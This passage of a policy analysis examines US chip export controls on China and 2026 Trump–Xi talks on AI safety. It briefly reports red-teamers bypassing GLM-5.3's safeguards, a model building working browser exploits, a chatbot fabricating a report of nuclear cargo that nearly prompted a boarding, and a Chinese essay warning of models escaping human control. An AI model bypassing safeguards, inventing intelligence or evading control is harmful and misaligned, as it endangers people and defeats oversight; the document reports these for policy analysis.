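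Chips may still be important even though the gap isn't growing. CSIS predicted before the end of 2025 that China's mix of smuggled, weakened and Chinese-made chips would "hit a wall" only once a single frontier model needed millions of chips. The largest known training run still uses far fewer. If CSIS is right, the controls will do most of their damage later, and the gap should be stable in 2026.

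The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers somewhat already, since with a better supply of chips they could have trained larger models and run more experiments. The evidence doesn't support an estimate of the delay in months.

### Whether scarcity made them more efficient

DeepSeek's work on V3 is the best evidence that the controls pushed Chinese labs to use computing power more efficiently. Its engineers had to solve a problem that existed only because Nvidia had slowed the H800's connections to satisfy American rules. Moonshot's experiments also support this. In 2026 it published a new way of passing information between a model's layers that matched the standard design with 20% less training compute. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that Moonshot is competing with OpenAI and Anthropic "with far, far fewer resources".

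But any developer benefits greatly from saving compute, and methods have improved quickly in the United States too, so some of this work would have happened without the controls. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' interest in other kinds of progress to both constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy.

Efficiency also makes up for only part of a shortage. A 20% saving in computing is equivalent to having 25% more chips. A developer with 50,000 chips could do the work of 62,500, but a rival with 300,000 would still have almost five times as many. When Chinese companies publish their methods, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do, the rival can also use them for the same gain.

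Kimi K3 is evidence against the strongest version of the argument, that hardship itself produces the best models. Moonshot relied on a very large model and Nvidia chips abroad. Lambert attributes K3's success to scaling known areas such as data, algorithms and training tasks, unlike DeepSeek R1, which came from a quick switch to reasoning models. Chinese engineers have learned to do more with each chip, but they still use more chips when they can get them.

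### Why they publish their models

A shortage of chips gives a company a reason to publish its model's weights, because others can then run the model on their own hardware and the developer gains users it could not serve itself. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that this could spread K3 far beyond Moonshot's own infrastructure. Few of those users could run it at home, since K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes even in a compressed 4-bit form and would need at least ten H200s just to hold the weights. Most people would use it through a cloud company.

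Moonshot still tries to earn money from its models before releasing their weights. It sold access to K3 and K3.1 Pro for about eleven or twelve days before the planned or actual release.

Companies have reasons to publish their models even without a chip shortage. A company that is behind can use a free model to attract developers and put pressure on its rivals' prices. Meta published Llama 3.1 and Amazon published Ergo, although export controls had not left either company short of chips. Scarcity therefore probably strengthens a strategy that some Chinese firms would have chosen anyway.

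### A protected market for Chinese chips

The controls' effect on demand for Chinese chips is easier to see. Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to grow by 60% in 2026, and each project like DeepSeek's adaptation of V4 makes Huawei's software more useful to the next customer. In AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026), experts say that tighter restrictions reduce China's access to chips in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop its own chips faster.

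Beijing also helped create this market, because its restrictions on Nvidia imports, like Washington's export controls, leave Chinese developers with slower chips and less mature software.

Chinese chipmakers cannot take full advantage of the demand either. The American rules on chips send customers to Huawei, but the rules on chipmaking equipment and memory keep it from supplying all of them. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) think Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

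### Safety testing

A company short of chips might cut safety work, because testing and monitoring a model take compute that could go to training or serving customers. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much compute they use for safety work, so the evidence is indirect.

Chinese models often have weak safeguards. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that did not work on protected Claude models. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but Epoch AI has independently shown that the danger is real. Bogaart,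 Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in Epoch AI's offline tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, without human help.

Yet the same companies have recently done more safety work. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August, Zhipu at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments. It also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), said that to their knowledge, Zhipu was the first Chinese developer to publicly give safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. In October, Moonshot described how it had measured and reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before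 publishing the weights. The model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks.

Both companies took these steps while chips were scarce, at about the time their models became useful to serious hackers. The models' danger explains the timing better than the chip supply does. Open release is also a more obvious cause of weak protection than a lack of compute, because a developer can't screen or monitor the use of copies that other people run.

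## Whether export controls help or hinder an agreement with China

Zhipu and Moonshot took these precautions without any agreement between governments. A rule binding every Chinese developer would need Beijing's consent, and people disagree about whether American chip controls make that consent easier or harder to get. If the controls give Washington bargaining strength, as Anthropic argues, China is likely to offer commitments on AI safety in exchange for looser controls. If they mainly destroy trust, China is likely to break off safety talks or retaliate when Washington tightens the controls.

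Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, while the United States both tightened and loosened its chip controls. These events allow only a rough test of whether the controls help or hinder an agreement, because the leaders were also concerned with trade, Taiwan and Iran.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump made a concession on chips shortly before his meetings with Xi began on 14 May. The US government cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. Together, the companies could buy up to about 750,000 chips, with more processing power than all the AI chips China had legally imported through 2025. Trump and Xi signed nothing on AI, though Trump told reporters on the flight home that they had discussed "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" and might work together on them.

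Neither government described the chips as part of a bargain. According to Fudan University, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Bloomberg TV that export controls were "not a major topic of discussion". Trump at first said the issue had not come up, and that China had not approved purchases of the H200 "because they chose not to".

CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither side's readout explicitly mentioned technology. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) referred to a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and according to the Heritage Foundation (2026) it raised concerns about rare earths, the metals that magnet and motor makers depend on. The main result on AI came out on 19 May, when a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments (Zhu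 (2026), in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described a narrower aim, a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

The United States appeared to have some bargaining power. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) says Beijing was trying to forestall new tariffs and export controls, so it presumably would have made some concession to avoid them. But Beijing was seeking a longer trade truce, and it offered no limits on Chinese AI.

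### Washington, September 2026

The AI talks before Xi's state visit were part of the trade consultations. He Lifeng, Bessent and Greer met for eight hours in New York on 20 September, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". The Chinese commentator Wang Zhiyuan writes in *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) that Greer had said chip controls were not on the agenda.

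This time the two governments announced nearly the same thing. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House announced both, but used the term "super intelligence" instead of "AI". Neither explained how the channel would work. Berkowitz points out that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to use it for, or what each side would tell the other. Wang says the main dispute is over who decides whether an incident threatens national security, and that China does not want the United States to set the threshold alone.

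Wang suggests that the channel came about so quickly because of a near miss. On 18 September CNN reported that an American military analyst had used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East during the conflict with Iran. The chatbot generated a report that the ship was carrying nuclear components. Aircraft were in the air and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst noticed that the report was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has connected the episode with the channel, so Wang's explanation rests on the order of events. If he is right, the two governments had a reason to cooperate that was unrelated to chips.

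The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). They extended their trade truce by two months.

The Chinese readout contains at most a hint about chips. According to 李 and 颜 (2026), in *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈*, Xi told Trump that the two countries should each play to their strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other. He may have been referring to the export controls, which China had criticised more plainly before the visit.

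The two leaders differed more openly over limits on AI. Before the talks, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also" (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). The same day, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to ensure that AI development "is always under human control" (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)).

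### Shenzhen, November 2026

The November meeting is the best test of whether tighter controls stop talks, because BIS released its rule on remote access only three days earlier. Xi still met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Their meeting on 19 November lasted about an hour.

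The two governments' accounts of what they agreed on AI differ considerably.

| Who | What he said about AI |
|---|---|
| Xi, in the Chinese readout | The two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control |
| Trump, in the Chinese readout | The two countries should cooperate more in agriculture, energy and super intelligence |
| Trump, to NBC | It would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but "we didn't get into the definition" |
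| Bessent, to CNBC | The leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously |

The Chinese readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), mentions neither minimum guardrails nor military AI. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan, but for the relationship as a whole. Trump's remarks are in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and Bessent's are in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

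Short readouts leave many things out, so Bessent may well be right about the military understanding. It would extend one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society called that the only concrete AI understanding between the two countries before the 2026 summits. Both governments publicly endorsed the Lima statement, but only the American side has described the Shenzhen understanding.

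The Chinese readout doesn't mention chips. Bessent said that Trump had taken a "very firm line" and that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy. He also said there had been a "paucity of orders" for it. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports no new agreement on advanced technology, tariffs or rare earths.

Washington has kept tightening its controls since the meeting. BIS blacklisted Megaspeed a week later, and in December Congress moved towards banning Blackwell sales to China for 18 months. Officials were due to hold the next round of their AI dialogue in November, but neither the Chinese readout nor Bessent's account mentions a separate session. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

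### How well the predictions did

Official contacts on AI began before 2026, so there is a slightly longer record to compare with the changes in the controls.

| Change in American chip controls | Official contacts on AI afterwards |
|---|---|
| October 2023: tightened | First dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and the Lima statement that November |
| December 2024: tightened for equipment and memory | No official dialogue in 2025 |
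| January to May 2026: eased for the H200 | Agreement in May to hold a new dialogue, and on the incident channel in September |
| 16 November 2026: tightened for rented chips | Leaders discuss AI three days later |

China has joined talks on AI both after Washington tightened the controls and after it eased them. Asia Society attributes the end of the Geneva dialogue mainly to its dependence on officials who left with the Biden administration, so the long gap in 2025 may not support the prediction about trust. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Wang notes that Beijing responded and still took part in the talks twelve days later.

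Trust may not matter much at this stage. Brookings has long run unofficial talks with Tsinghua University on AI and national security. *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026) says mutual interest has sustained the talks without mutual trust, even in tense periods. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) argues from the Chinese side that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

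But a government risks little by talking and much more by letting foreign inspectors into its data centres. Years of chip controls could make Beijing refuse inspections even if it still attends meetings, and nothing in 2026 tested that. Three days is also too short to see how China will respond to the November rule. The rule's licensing deadline is in February, and the trade truce expires on 10 January.

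The prediction about bargaining did no better. China has not publicly offered any safety commitment in return for chips, but Washington doesn't seem to have asked for one, so nobody knows how Beijing would have responded. Beijing also wasn't eager to have the H200, the year's one large concession. According to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026), the licensed chips still weren't shipping in mid-September. Nvidia sold some in the autumn and then stopped shipping.

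### Chinese countermeasures

China retaliated against American trade policy in 2025 by putting export controls on rare earths, its strongest source of leverage. The Associated Press describes these controls as a response to American tariffs, so they are weak evidence of how Beijing reacts to chip controls.

China's export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals gave it something to trade. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), China agreed in November 2025 to "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on these minerals and to end its retaliation against American semiconductor manufacturers. In May 2026 its rare-earth exports were still about 50% below their earlier level, and in September the White House was still working to get shipments back to "appropriate levels".

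On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that Chinese companies have already published as open source would be exempt. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

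The draft came a month before the November rule, so it can't be retaliation for it. It may be a general response to American controls, and China could later offer to relax it in exchange for chips. The commerce ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse, and a licensing system could also serve that purpose. If Beijing wanted to stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model abroad, it would need a legal power of roughly this kind. But the draft exempts published technology, so it would not restrict open-weight models already in circulation.

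### Fear of losing control

Chinese officials have their own reasons to discuss AI safety. Xi spoke of human control at both the September and November meetings. In November an essay on global AI governance in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

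Some Chinese concerns are about American companies. Scott Singer, also of Carnegie, told ThePrint before the September talks that the Chinese side had asked whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. A Tsinghua scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other.

These fears make it hard to credit the chip controls for China's willingness to talk, because a government that worries about losing control of AI would want an incident channel even without the controls. The fears also don't show that Beijing would accept limits, since a journal essay isn't binding and Xi's phrase about human control is vague enough to fit almost any policy.

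For most of 2026, however, the American president was more openly opposed to limits than the Chinese one. Trump told NBC that minimum guardrails would be good, but said the same day that he opposed strong regulations meant to control and suppress super intelligence and would not allow them. China prefers global rules made through the United Nations, a position its foreign ministry repeated in September while offering to continue the dialogue with Washington (Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026)). A president who doesn't want binding limits has no reason to trade chips for them, so the year's results may reflect Trump's views more than any effect of the controls.

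### Whether arms treaties came only after parity

Some people who want to ease the controls argue that nuclear treaties came only once the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States. If they are right, an AI agreement may have to wait until China catches up too.

The claim holds for the treaties that limited the number of weapons. The first, SALT I in 1972, came when the United States and the Soviet Union had roughly comparable arsenals of long-range missiles. But parity wasn't necessary for agreements that reduced a shared danger without setting the balance of forces. In 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, they set up a hotline and signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground, even though the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads.

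Berkowitz reports that some people have compared the new AI channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", and the comparison fits this history. The channel leaves the American lead as it is, so China could accept it while behind. Equal limits on training runs would require more, and the precedent of 1972 is more relevant to them. Parity is also harder to define in AI, because Chinese models are a few months behind American ones while American companies have at least five times as much compute.

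The phrase "strategic stability" invites the same comparison, because Cold War negotiators used it for a balance in which neither side gains by striking first. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* cautions that in China's new formula the phrase refers as much to politics and economics as to military power. Trump and Xi's use of it does not mean they are preparing an arms treaty for AI.

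### Linking chips to the safety talks

Many who write about the dialogue want to keep chips out of it. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) make the most detailed case in a Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They want technical experts from both governments to exchange methods for testing models and reducing a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and unreliable systems in critical infrastructure. Neither side would give anything up in return for what the other does. They adopt Sheehan's idea of "parallel" action, in which each government takes precautions because it thinks them wise.

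They reject a deal in which the United States would sell China more powerful chips if China restrained its open-source models, because China would see pressure on those models as a hidden attempt to hold back its industry. They also want each government to send technical experts as well as senior officials. At talks in Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

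People with quite different views on chips favor keeping export controls separate from safety talks. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, wants the controls tightened as far as possible and wants narrow safety talks that leave them out. He hopes these talks will lead to agreements that constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. The analyst Paul Triolo wants the governments to define red lines on matters such as cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both aims too ambitious for now.

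Experience with other dialogues supports a narrow start. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a permanent forum modelled partly on the agreement under which the two countries' militaries discuss safety at sea. They find that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some use in them. The Tsinghua scholar also favours narrow, practical topics and calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic".

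The events of November also support keeping chips out of the AI dialogue. If the dialogue had included chips, the rule of 16 November would have given Beijing an obvious reason to cancel the talks. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the military understanding.

Parallel action is weak because each government does only what it would have been willing to do alone. That is enough for a hotline or for sharing test methods. But a limit on training runs requires each country to give something up, and each would accept it only if the other did the same. This is even clearer for foreign inspections. Supporters of linkage would therefore let China buy chips or use American-made ones abroad only while inspectors could verify that its developers met agreed safety duties. This proposal is close to Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, and it would use the bargaining strength that Anthropic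 expects from an American lead.

Officials could combine the two approaches by starting with incidents and test methods, then linking chips to limits in a later, separate negotiation. MacCarthy and Schonander would allow separate talks on export controls or international regulation. By then, though, the United States may have traded its concessions for something else.

### Using the same concession twice

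A government can obtain something by easing an export control only if the other side believes the control would otherwise stay. Suppose access to a certain number of chips is worth 10 to Beijing, in arbitrary units. Beijing would then accept trade and safety terms with a combined burden of up to 10. If it has already made trade concessions with a burden of 8, it would accept safety duties with a burden of at most 2. If Washington has promised the chips unconditionally, Beijing has no reason to accept any safety duties in exchange for them.

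Washington seems to have tied at least one control to trade already. In November 2025, the month of the rare-earths deal, BIS suspended its rule on companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, the day the trade truce expires. If Washington restored the rule because China had refused to let inspectors examine its models, Beijing could call this a breach of the truce and cut off rare earths again. Because of that risk, threatening to restore the rule would not be a very convincing way to get safety commitments.

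The H200 is a slightly different case. China did not agree to test its models in return for the chip, so Washington could still make testing a condition of future licences. It would then be asking China to agree to testing in exchange for a chip that Washington recently offered without that condition, and that Chinese companies have bought only in modest numbers.

Washington can still offer things that China wants more. Chipmaking equipment is probably the most valuable, but it would be a poor choice for a first exchange. China could keep using the machines after breaking the agreement, and they would permanently reduce its need for American chips. China could also keep any Blackwell chips it received, but those lose value as newer chips come out.

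Rented chips suit a conditional deal better than chips sold outright, because a cloud company can cut off a customer the same day. BIS could license foreign data centres on the condition that their Chinese customers let an agreed body test their models, and withdraw the licence if the customers stopped allowing the tests. Beijing might object to American officials setting the terms, and would probably ask for similar access to American models.

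Congress may soon pass the 18-month ban on Blackwell exports, which would make it much harder for a president to offer those chips to Xi. Supporters of the ban may see this as an advantage, since it would also keep Trump from trading the chips for a minor concession such as soybean purchases.
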